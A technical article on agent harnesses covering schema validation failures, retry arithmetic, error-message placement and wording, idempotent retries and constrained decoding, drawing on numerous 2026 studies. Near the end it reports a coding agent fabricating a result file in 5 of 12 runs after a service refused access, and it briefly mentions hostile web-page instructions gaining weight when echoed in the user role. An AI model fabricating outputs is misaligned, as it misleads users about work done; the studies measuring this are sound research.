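The change also affects score comparisons. *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild programs from scratch, uses mini-SWE-agent because its simplicity should leave the models as the only source of differences in performance. That is a good reason to use the same version for every model, but some models may still be better at tool calls and others at code blocks. SWE-bench warns that, because version 2 invokes actions differently, its scores aren't necessarily comparable with those from version 1. The SWE-bench leaderboard can't isolate the effect of tool calls, though, because the version 2 runs also stopped setting the temperature to 0.

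The text mode remains available for models that can't make tool calls. *Mini SWE Agent*, the project's page on the Python package index, presents it as an advantage that the agent can run with any model, since any model can write a code block. Lieret and colleagues recommend marking the code block with backticks for most models, but suggest also trying XML tags with small or open-source ones.

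## Validation and retry across nine models in 2026

For *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) collected 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to fill in JSON records, including every retry and the error message that led to it.

Each run took one question through three steps. In the "identify" step, the model listed the people, places and other entities in the question and gave each a short identifier. In "gather", it wrote facts about them and a note on how well the facts covered the question. In "answer", it gave an answer, a confidence level and the identifiers of the entities that supported the answer. Each step had its own schema, which Verma wrote with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and limits. The prompt contained the schema and an instruction to return only JSON, without a code fence.

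If a reply failed validation, the harness left it in the conversation, appended Pydantic's error message and asked again. It allowed up to three retries per step and ended the run if all four attempts failed. Harnesses like this are common. For example, Spring AI, a framework for Java programs that use language models, has an option that appends the validation error to the prompt and makes up to three attempts by default.

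No program acted on the records in Verma's study. Much of the study still applies to agents, because a tool call is also a JSON record with required fields, patterns and limits, and a harness rejects a bad one in the same way. The failure rates are less likely to apply, because they depend on Verma's schemas and on a setup that relied only on the prompt to make the model follow them, without a provider's tool-call interface or enforcement during generation. Verma also didn't test whether the answers were correct, so the study doesn't measure how often a check accepts a mistake.

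### One message for two mistakes

Every identifier had to match this pattern:

```
^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$
```

The first character must be a lower-case letter. The numbers in braces require 2 to 30 more characters, each a lower-case letter, digit or underscore, so the whole identifier has 3 to 31 characters.

One question involved a building named after its address, and a GPT-5.6 model gave it the identifier `888_7th_avenue`. This is a sensible rendering of the name, but it fails the check because the first character isn't a letter. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, although the task instructions didn't include adding a word in front.

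The string `massachusetts_institute_of_technology` starts with a letter and contains only allowed characters, but it is 37 characters long. A finite automaton for the pattern is still in an accepting state after the first 31 characters, `massachusetts_institute_of_tech`, and the next letter sends it to the dead state.

The error message is the same for both identifiers:

```
String should match pattern '^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$'
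```

This is true, but it doesn't indicate whether the model should change the first character or shorten the name. To find out, the model has to read the pattern and count characters, which language models do badly because they process text in chunks of several characters. If the schema had declared the maximum length separately instead of in the pattern, Pydantic's message for the second identifier would have been `String should have at most 31 characters`.

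The message can also mislead an engineer who reads it in a log into allowing more kinds of character, which cannot fix an identifier that is too long. Verma tested this change with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, using a looser pattern that accepted capitals, hyphens and a digit at the start but kept the limit of 31 characters. Identifiers that broke the rule by starting with a digit went from four to none, while those that were too long went from four to ten. These were new runs with very few failures, so the increase may be chance.

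### Nine models, four kinds of failure

Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed. These totals include some runs with altered schemas, while the table covers only runs with the original schemas.

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common failure | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | code fence | 142 of 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | code fence | 82 of 82 |
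| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | copied schema | 70 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | length | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | pattern | 69 of 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | pattern | 84 of 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | length | 84 of 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | pattern | 85 of 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | pattern | 82 of 82 |

Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the overall failure rate is 9.3%. With retries, 948 of the 973 runs completed the three steps, and 24 of the 25 that didn't were runs of Haiku 4.5.

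GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates for different reasons. When GPT-4o failed, it usually returned the schema itself, with its `properties` and `required` keys, instead of a record that fitted it. A clearer prompt might help with that, but it would do little for Sonnet 4.6, whose failed replies were usually just over a length limit. Nine of its answers had 417 to 500 characters when the limit was 400, and eight of its coverage notes had 251 to 315 when the limit was 250.

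Verma raised the length limits and rechecked the same 178 stored replies from Sonnet 4.6. Every length error disappeared, and the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. The 18 rejected replies were false positives if whoever wrote the schema picked a limit such as 250 characters because it looked reasonable, but not if the limit matched a real constraint, such as the size of a database column.

Verma used the first questions in two public collections, HotpotQA and FinanceBench, instead of a random sample. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and FinanceBench questions are about company filings. Three of the models answered only HotpotQA questions. The mix of failures also changed with the subject. Sonnet 5 failed on about 21% of attempts in each collection, but code fences made up 81.4% of its failures on HotpotQA and 25.0% on FinanceBench.

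A program sorted the failures into categories, and Verma checked its labels by hand. Verma agreed with the program on 140 of 144 failures when its label was on the screen, but on only 69 of 100 in a later check with the label hidden. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Pydantic had recorded a field as too long and Verma couldn't confirm it by eye. Those length counts are probably sound, since software counts characters exactly and 251 is hard to tell from 250 by eye. A more serious weakness is that one person wrote the schemas, the program and all the labels, and nobody else has tested whether the categories make sense.

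### What a code fence hides

Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. This caused an error because the harness passed the whole reply to a JSON parser, and JSON can't start with a backtick. mini-SWE-agent, by contrast, relies on code fences to find a command.

Removing a fence looks like a safe repair, since a fenced JSON record has only one plausible reading. It is also safer than mini-SWE-agent's search for a code block. Verma's code removes an opening fence only from the start of the reply and a closing fence only from the end, so it leaves backticks inside the record alone, and the remaining text must still pass the full check.

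Across all models, 681 failed replies were wrapped in code fences. Verma removed the fences and checked the contents again, and 327 of the replies (48.0%) were valid. The harness had rejected these only because of the fences. Counting them as valid would lower the overall failure rate from 28.2% to 20.0%.

The other 354 contained a second error: 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a required field. The model couldn't have learned this from the error message, because Pydantic has to parse the text as JSON before it can check any field, and parsing fails at the opening backtick. The message begins `Invalid JSON:` and describes only that failure. A model that fixes the reported error by removing the fence then fails again on a limit that its first reply had already broken.

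Of Haiku 4.5's 640 fenced replies, 54.7% had a second, hidden error, compared with 9.8% (4 of 41) of Sonnet 5's. Removing the fences would therefore fix nearly all of Sonnet 5's fenced failures but fewer than half of Haiku's.

The fences can also distort a test of a new prompt. Verma tried two stricter prompts on Haiku 4.5, one with emphatic warnings in capitals and one with an example of a right and a wrong reply. The share of attempts that failed because of a fence fell from 49.0% to 33.9% with the warnings and 25.0% with the examples. Meanwhile the share labelled as too long rose from 14.4% to 16.4% and 22.7%, as if the stricter prompts had made the model wordier. But when Verma also counted the length errors inside fences, the shares were 37.8%, 30.2% and 36.9%. The model hadn't become wordier, and fewer fences were hiding the long fields. (The runs with the new prompts were few and came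 later than the others, so they are no basis for choosing between the prompts.)

Pydantic has another layer that can hide errors in the same way. It checks rules that involve several fields, such as whether a stated count equals the length of a list, only after each field has passed individually. The study found no reply that broke such a rule, but 1,122 of the 1,126 failed replies never reached that stage.

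### Where the retries went

Haiku 4.5's attempts show what hidden errors do to a retry budget. The failures at the third and fourth attempts follow from Verma's totals:

| Attempt | Steps trying | Failed | Failed with a fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Second | 475 | 235 | 165 |
| Third | 235 | 144 | 0 |
| Fourth | 144 | 24 | 0 |

After one error message about invalid JSON, roughly two thirds of the replies omitted the code fence, and after a second message all of them did. From the third attempt on, every failure was a length error. Most of the 144 steps that failed at the third attempt passed at the fourth, after an error message that stated the length limit.

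All 24 steps that ran out of attempts ended on a length limit, and in each one the first attempt had already broken the limit on the same field. In 23 of them, the first two attempts failed because of the fence, and the model didn't receive the length error until after its third attempt. That left only one of its three retries to fix the length.

The other failed run, by GPT-4o mini, had a different cause. Verma's schema for the final step applied the identifier pattern to the list of supporting entities, but the prompt didn't mention this rule, so the model could learn it only from the error message after breaking it. The model's first attempt at this step failed for another reason. Its second broke the rule and returned an error message naming the pattern, but the third and fourth attempts broke the rule again.

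### The arithmetic of retries

Retries look extremely effective if each attempt is independent of the others, like a roll of a die. Suppose an agent has to get through 50 steps and each attempt at a step fails with probability 5%. Without retries, all 50 steps have to pass the first time:

```
0.95^50 ≈ 0.08
```

Only about 8% of runs finish. With one retry, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025:

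```
(1 - 0.05^2)^50 = 0.9975^50 ≈ 0.88
```

Now about 88% finish. With three retries per step, the figure is above 99.9%.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on how predictable an agent's environment needs to be, has the same formula and adds that retries are limited in practice. Dividing a fixed total of retries equally among steps gives longer runs fewer per step, but a harness has no reason to do this. If the 50-step agent has five retries for the entire run and can use them at any step, about 94% of runs finish, which is more than with one retry reserved for each step. This favours mini-SWE-agent's arrangement, in which failed attempts count towards an overall limit, although one step that keeps failing can use up the whole allowance.

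The 5% figure is only useful if a retry is as likely to fail as a first attempt, which wasn't true for Haiku 4.5. All of its first attempts failed, so if retries had been equally likely to fail, no step would ever have passed, yet 451 of the 475 eventually did. Its average failure rate of 66.1% also gives the wrong result. The probability of four failures in a row would be 0.661^4, or about 19%, which comes to 91 failed steps instead of the actual 24. The formula therefore overestimates how often the fences cause a step to fail, because the model mostly stopped using them after an error.

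Assuming that attempts are independent is too optimistic for the length limits. If they were independent, the contents of the first reply would not help predict whether the fourth would fail. Of Haiku 4.5's 475 first attempts, 261 were valid apart from the fence and 214 had another error. By chance, about 13 of the 24 steps that exhausted their four attempts should have come from the 261, but all 24 came from the 214, and in each of them the same field was too long in all four attempts. Of the 24, 23 were "gather" steps, where only 21 of 166 first attempts were valid apart from the fence.

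A failed attempt suggests that the next one may fail too. The limit may be too tight for the model, or the question may need a long answer, and a retry doesn't change either of these.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites SWE-agent with GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Zhanfu Yang (2026) examined Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt. It solved 81.2% within three attempts, compared with the 98.6% expected if the attempts had been independent.

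Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stay in the conversation and mislead the model, and recommends clearing them before a retry. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Yang's statistical model uses one success rate for the first attempt and a lower one for all later attempts. It fits the Verdent figures almost perfectly, but only because Yang calculated the second rate from those same figures. Hard tasks would produce the same gap, since a task that defeats an agent once will often defeat it again. Yang's other examples had an even larger gap, although every attempt started afresh. One of these agents, USEagent, solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but would have solved 86.7% within five if the attempts were independent.

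Long runs can be more likely to succeed when failures cluster. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of calls to online services, GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of single segments. If segments succeeded or failed independently, it would complete about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which didn't recheck everything in the earlier segments. The rest is probably because a model that handles the start of a task usually handles the remainder, so failures are concentrated in a few runs. A harness will therefore use most of its retries on a few steps or tasks.

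### Is it the message or the extra attempt?

Every retry in Verma's study included an error message, so we can't directly tell whether the message helped or the model only needed another try. For Haiku 4.5's fences, the message is the more likely explanation because Verma ran this model at temperature 0.

For other mistakes, retrying from scratch can work better than giving the model feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) gave small coding models 378 short Python tasks and up to eight retries, at a higher temperature to vary the replies. Some retries repeated the original request without mentioning the failure. Others showed the model its failed program, either with only a notice that it was wrong or with the test results as well. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% of the tasks when it started afresh and 68.8% in both conditions where it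 saw its failed program. Adding the test results made no detectable difference. Models that saw their old program tended to write it again with few changes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference between starting afresh and seeing the failed program was about one percentage point.

This doesn't fully apply to format errors. Old code hinders a retry when the program is built on the wrong idea and needs a new one. A record wrapped in a code fence or a note that is 20 characters too long needs only a small correction to otherwise fine text, so keeping the old text in view should do less harm.

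Amit Verma proposes changing the harness to remove the fence first, check the record inside, and include any errors in the retry message. Of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, 354 reported only invalid JSON when the record inside also broke the schema. All 354 could have included the schema error too. In 23 steps, the model was first told about the length error after its third attempt, which left one retry to fix it. With the change, it would have had three. Verma hasn't tested whether more of these steps would have passed.

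Some evidence suggests that how well a model recovers from a rejected command depends on how much information the error message contains. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models plan moves in 50 text games, with four attempts per game. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 14 games when the message said only that a command wasn't allowed. It won 18 when the message also identified the rejected command, and 36 when the message also listed up to 12 commands that were allowed at that point.

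If a note must be under 250 characters, the harness can't list every valid note, but it can report the limit, the current length and how much to cut, so the model doesn't have to count. Some errors appear only after the model has fixed earlier ones, so the retry budget has to allow extra attempts. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, built a recipe service that deliberately includes such a case. The service reports that the oats need certification only after the agent has replaced the flour with a brand certified for people with coeliac disease.

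## How the wording and placement of an error message change the next attempt

The designer of a harness has to choose both how an error message to the model is worded and where it appears in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested the effect of placement by giving 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same tool errors in several positions and recording what each model did next. The errors came from the tools rather than from a pattern check, but one kind closely resembles a pattern mismatch.

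### Kinds of error

Woo and colleagues sort errors by the right response to them:

- Transient: a dropped connection or a rate limit. The model should repeat the same call.
- Fixable: the error names something to change, as in `old_string must not be empty`. The model should correct the value and call again.
- Unrecoverable: for example, the agent lacks permission. It should stop and tell the user.
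- Ambiguous: a missing file, or a command that ended with an error code. The right response depends on the situation.

Most pattern mismatches are fixable. The toy agent's `Click[12]` needs a lower-case `c`, and `click[the red one]` needs a number. A fixed pattern never produces a transient error, because the same string always gives the same result. But it can produce an unrecoverable one. If the agent writes `delete[12]` and no permitted action deletes anything, rewriting the action won't help.

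### One failed call in four forms

Suppose a user asks about flight KX204, and the model calls the tool `flight_status` with `flight=KX-204`. The tool returns this error:

```
Invalid parameters: flight must have no hyphen, as in KX204
```

The harness could present this failure to the model in four ways:

1. Error left in place. The history contains the user's question, the failed call and the error as the tool's result.
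2. Guidance added. The history is the same, but the tool's result ends with an extra sentence. For a fixable error, it tells the model to call the tool again with the corrected value.
3. Exchange removed. The harness deletes the failed call and its result. It adds a note to the end of the user's question, followed by the same guidance sentence:

```
Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called flight_status
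with flight=KX-204 and it failed with: Invalid parameters: flight
must have no hyphen, as in KX204
```

4. Exchange kept, with a new turn. The failed call and the error stay where they were, and the note and guidance follow as a new message in the user's role.

### What the models did next

The first experiment used six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and 60 scenarios with tools that look things up, such as flight times and parcels. With a transient error left in place, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. Fixable errors gave these shares of correct next actions, in per cent:

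| Model | Error left in place | Guidance added | Exchange replaced by note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 93 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38 | 100 | 87 | 98 |

Adding one sentence fixed most of the problem here. It helped less with transient errors, where Qwen3-8B improved only from 0% to 8%.

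When an unrecoverable error was left in place, the same five models stopped every time, while Llama-3.1-8B stopped in only 2% of cases. This suggests that several of the models were following a habit more than diagnosing the error. For most of them the habit was to give up, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was to keep calling. The note without guidance made some models keep calling when they should have stopped. With that note, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after only 30% of unrecoverable errors, and Qwen3-8B after 60%.

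Llama-3.1-8B never stopped (0 of 60) when the failed exchange was removed, even when the text included "Do not call any tool again." A new user message after the failed exchange made it stop in 59 of 60 cases. This worked only if the failed call was still in the history. Llama-3.3-70B shows the harm from removal more clearly, because Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever stopped in the ordinary form either. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the error left in place, 2% with the exchange removed, and 100% with the exchange kept and a note added in a new turn.

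When the two Llama models are excluded, keeping or removing the exchange made almost no difference on average in these synthetic scenarios. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real sessions of a coding agent. Qwen3.6-27B chose correctly in 57.8% of these cases with the exchange kept and 45.6% with it removed. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models did about 34 percentage points better with the exchange kept and a note added than with the error simply left in place. There were only six sessions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

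The role of a text also matters outside tool use. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a wrong claim, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to another role, such as a user message. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

A harness with text actions may already use something close to the fourth form. For example, the first version of mini-SWE-agent has no separate tool messages, so it sends a format error as a new user message after the failed reply.

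### Knowing which kind of error it is

Woo and colleagues then built the fourth form into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to recognise errors from their text and infer their likely kind. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, this raised success on openly reported errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. For the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from temporary faults, where success rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. ToolMaze counts a run with a permanent fault as a success if the agent stops, so some of these successes left the task unfinished.

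A second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, showed no measurable gain. It scores the final state of a multi-turn task, and one better decision along the way may not change that state.

The engine's rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9%, and none for the rest. Woo and colleagues also tested a harness that was given the exact type of every fault. It scored 16.8 and 18.5 points higher than the engine in the two size groups, even though it put the guidance in the tool message, which was usually the weaker position. Identifying the type of error therefore seems to matter more than putting the guidance in the best place.

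A harness that refuses an action after a pattern check doesn't need to interpret another program's error text, because it applied the rule itself.

### Does showing the failed action invite a repeat?

Keeping the failed call in view could also encourage the model to copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this. Let C be the conversation before the attempt, a the action that fails and o the resulting error. The "corrective gain" is

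```
G = log p(a | C) - log p(a | C, a, o)
```

where p is the probability that the model writes the action a. If G is positive, the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the action. For all six models that Gumaan tested, G was negative. Given a choice of four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that the runtime had recorded the call. This kept 83% of the effect, so most of it came from the presence of the call itself and little from the error message. Several common remedies did badly:

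- An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat.
- Quoting the call again in the error message made a repeat more likely.
- Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option in a test where a model with half a billion parameters chose its own actions. Exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% of its failed actions, because at temperature 0 the same context produces the same action.

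Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Blocking the failed string during generation cut exact repeats to 8%. Neither change raised the share of tasks the model solved.

These models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When Woo and colleagues calculated G for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, it was positive on average, and the record made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases. The case for hiding the failed action is therefore weak for these larger models.

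Yang's advice to clear failed attempts before a retry also requires either a change elsewhere in the context or some randomness in the model's sampling. SWE-agent's retries meet this condition because the failed reply and its error stay in the context until a valid reply arrives.

### What the model doesn't already know

In Ray and Goyal's text games, models did much better when the error message listed permitted commands. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The plain error message gave only the number of the failed command. The fuller message also listed permitted commands, including one to take the spork out of the chest, and the model's next plan worked. The second model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, gained about as much from such lists as the Qwen model did. The Llama model won 8 of the 50 games with the plain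 message, 9 when the message identified the rejected command, and 29 when it also listed the alternatives. Messages in ordinary prose worked about as well as JSON with the same information.

A study of database queries seems to point the other way. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, built LAST-CQ, a system that translates questions into Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j. It checks each query against the database and sends failures back to a model for correction. In one version, the correcting model received hints that another model wrote from the database's schema (its labels, relationships and properties). In the other, it received the raw database error. Across 1,917 failed queries, the corrected query matched the reference result in 20.9% of cases with hints and 19.9% with raw errors.

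The two results are compatible. LAST-CQ's correcting model had the schema in its prompt in both versions, so the hints mostly repeated information it already had. Ray and Goyal's models had no such list of possible commands, which depended on the state of the game.

Stronger models need even less help with a badly formed call. Xu and Wu (2026) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When a call had a value in the wrong format, the models recovered in 79% to 83% of runs whichever error message they received, even "Operation failed." The model could see its own call and usually work out the mistake.

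The wording mattered much more when the cause of the error was outside the call. After a rate limit, the message "Wait before retrying." led to recovery in 6% of runs, because most agents ended their turn. Naming the call to repeat raised the recovery rate to 88%. After an expired login, a message that gave only the cause led to recovery in 82% of runs. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which these agents couldn't do, lowered the rate to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

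The error message for a pattern mismatch therefore matters most when the rule or the permitted values aren't in the model's context, as with the identifier rule missing from Amit Verma's prompt. The message should also suggest only steps the agent can take.

### Which errors LAST-CQ recovered from

Prokopiou and colleagues classified 239 of the failed queries by error type. The system recovered from 88% of the 75 schema violations, such as a label that doesn't exist, and 49% of the 119 runtime errors. It recovered from one of the 13 type mismatches and none of the 31 syntax errors.

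The last figure matters for pattern checks because a pattern mismatch is a kind of syntax error, but this group's rates are probably too low. The system failed to recover only 118 of all 1,917 queries, and about 113 of those appear to be in the classified group, so the group is far from a random sample. In Verma's study, Haiku 4.5 eventually corrected most of its format errors.

A query also counts as "recovered" as long as the new version returns something. LAST-CQ treats an empty result as a failure and asks the model to loosen the query, but an empty result was correct for 230 of the 1,917 queries. In the version with raw errors, 54 of these 230 returned data when they should have returned nothing. So a false positive can do more harm than wasting a turn, because the model may replace a correct action with a wrong one that passes the check.

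### A refused action hasn't run

After a timeout, the request may have been lost, it may have run without the reply arriving, or it may still be on its way. Retrying can therefore run the action twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services for tasks such as charging customers, sending email and deploying software. When the first request was still on its way, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They usually checked whether the first request had taken effect, found that it hadn't, and sent another, and then both ran.

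More careful checking can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. The agent can't tell a late request from a lost one until the late one arrives. Because it has to resend lost requests to finish the task, it will also resend late ones. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry so that the service performs the action only once. When every service accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

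After errors that clearly meant nothing had run, the rate was 0.4%. A pattern refusal belongs in this group because the harness runs the actions itself, so a refused action has certainly not run. Asking the model for a new action therefore can't make the refused action run twice.

This holds only if the harness rejects the whole reply. If a reply contains three tool calls and the first two run before the third fails its check, a model that resends all three will repeat the first two. Li found duplicates in 25% of runs with a similar fault, where a batch of database entries stopped halfway. The harness can avoid this by checking every call before running any.

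It should also tell the model that nothing ran, which error messages often leave out. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, collected 21 errors from ten MCP servers. The prose named a cause in 19 of them, but none contained enough information to decide whether repeating the call was safe. (Mehan deliberately avoided timeouts and other risky failures, so this sample may not be typical.)

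### A refusal message for the toy agent

If the toy agent writes `click[the red one]` on a page with 14 links, a harness could reply:

```
Not run: click needs a link number, not a description.
This page has links 1 to 14. Links 3 and 12 contain the word "red".
Reply with one action in the form click[number].
```

The first line states that nothing has changed and identifies the faulty part. The second lists permitted values, the information that helped most in Ray and Goyal's games. The third is an instruction the agent can carry out. It uses `number` instead of a real example such as `click[12]` because a model might copy the example, and the check would then accept a click on the wrong link.

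The message doesn't quote the refused action in full. The action is already in the history, and a second copy could encourage a very small model to repeat it. The text inside the brackets may also come from a web page. Woo and colleagues warn that a model may give hostile instructions more weight if they reappear in the user's role.

For `delete[12]`, asking for a correction would be the wrong response. A better message would be:

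```
Not run: delete isn't available, and no other action removes items.
Use finish to tell the user that you can't do this.
```

### When to stop asking

If each error message contains the same information as the last, extra attempts soon stop helping. When Ray and Goyal raised the limit from four attempts to eight on 15 of their games, neither model won any more with the plain error message. With the list of permitted commands, Llama went from 9 wins to 11 and Qwen from 11 to 12. In LAST-CQ, 80% of the queries that needed correction took only one round.

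Work on debugging code shows a similar pattern, though with older models. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) tested a system that allowed at most five attempts, and found that the share of remaining problems solved fell exponentially with each new attempt.

Restarting with an empty history has mixed results. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), well-timed restarts raised one Llama model's accuracy from 72.6% to 82.8%. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), an empty history changed how the coding agents failed but didn't raise their success rate.

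If the pattern is fixed and the model sends exactly the same string again, the check will refuse it again, so the harness should change something before it asks a third time. It could list the permitted actions, add randomness to the model's choices, or block the failed string. If that doesn't help, it should stop retrying. A model that makes a different mistake each time may be making progress, so the harness should let it use its remaining retries. If no permitted action can achieve the agent's goal, even the first request for a corrected action is pointless.

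The agent then needs to report the problem honestly. Woo and colleagues tested this with a coding agent, Qwen Code. In each of six small projects, the agent had to fetch data from a service and write a result file, but the service always refused access, so any result file was fabricated. Without the recovery layer in the engine, the agent wrote one in 5 of 12 runs. It also requested the data repeatedly, on average 7.7 times with one model and 3.8 times with the other. With the layer on, the agent received a note that retrying wouldn't help and that it should tell the user. In all 12 runs, it made a single request, reported the refusal and wrote no file.

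## Enforcing the pattern while the text is generated

The checks described so far run after the model has finished writing. A program with access to the model's token probabilities can instead block, at each step, any token that would break the pattern. This technique, called constrained decoding, prevents most format errors, so the harness has far fewer actions to refuse. But it also prevents the model from giving any answer that the pattern leaves out, even a correct one.

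### Masking tokens

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often several characters long. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model picks one. Constrained decoding works like this:

1. Before generation starts, the program compiles the pattern into a finite automaton.
2. For each state of the automaton, it runs the characters of every token through the automaton. The state allows a token if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards.
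3. During generation, it looks up the tokens that the current state allows and sets the probabilities of all the others to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token, moves the automaton to the resulting state, and returns to step 3.

The model can end its text only in an accepting state.

In the toy agent's automaton for `click[12]`, the text `click[` leads to state 6, where a digit has to follow. The tokens `1`, `12` and `12]` are all possible there, while `]` and `the` aren't. If the program picks `12]`, the automaton passes through state 7 to state 8, where the model can only stop.

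*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes an early form of this method. A common approach at the time was to test every token in the vocabulary at each step, which meant 50,257 tokens for the small model GPT-2. Willard and Louf ran these tests once, in advance, and stored the results in a table, so lookup time no longer grew with the vocabulary. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes a similar table that also gives the next state for each token.

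A finite automaton can't handle nested brackets, so Willard and Louf outlined an extension to pushdown automata, which use a stack as memory. The automaton adds an entry to the stack at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket, so it can tell which brackets are still open. Outlines, a library that grew out of Willard and Louf's work, uses regular expressions, while the newer XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars, according to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026). The rules of a context-free grammar can refer to themselves, so they can describe nested JSON. *XGrammar-2* (2026) presents a grammar-based engine for agents.

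Enforcing the pattern now slows generation only moderately. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma (2026) tested a JSON constraint in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and generation took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long as without it.

Masking relies on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, so a token that is valid in its own position may not fit with the others. In Dang and Ermon's example of a two-character decimal number, `1.` and `.1` are both valid, but a model that chooses each character separately could take the dot from both and write `..`. Their method chooses among whole sequences that fit the automaton. On a function-calling benchmark, it raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5%.

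### What happens to the model's preferred answer

Suppose the toy agent is about to write an action, and the model gives the next token a probability of 0.7 for `press`, 0.2 for `click` and 0.1 for `search`. The grammar has no `press`, so the program removes it and rescales the other two:

```
click:   0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67
search:  0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33
```

The action will now be well formed. If the model was going to press a button on the page, `click` is the correct name for that action, and the mask may have avoided a second request. If it was going to press the Enter key, neither `click` nor `search` does the same thing, so the mask has forced a different action. A check after generation would have rejected `press[Enter]`, and the error message could have stated that the agent has no keyboard. With the mask, the model gets no such message, and the log shows an ordinary click or search.

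The same thing can happen in the middle of a name. Under Amit Verma's limit of 31 characters, a mask could turn `massachusetts_institute_of_technology` into `massachusetts_institute_of_tech`. The shortened name is harmless if it is only a label, but not if another program uses it to look something up.

Masking also distorts the choice between valid actions, because it considers only the next token. Suppose that after `click` the model would give a link number only 5% of the time and otherwise write a description such as `[the red one]`, while all its searches would be valid. Without the mask, it would write a valid click with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and a valid search with probability 0.1, so a valid search would be ten times as likely. With the mask, it writes `click` two times out of three and then has to supply a link number.

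To avoid this, the program would have to weight each token by the probability that the rest of the text will fit the pattern. Sun and Meel (2026) explain in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that masking only establishes whether that probability is zero. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, so they estimate the probability with a simpler statistical model that approximates the language model.

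### When the right answer is to call no tool

A grammar that lists only tool names prevents the model from declining to call a tool. If a user asks a legal question and the only tools report the weather and the time, the model has to call one of them. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) included the answer `None` in the grammar and measured whether models declined less often even when they still could. Lee didn't test a grammar without `None`, because every model would score zero.

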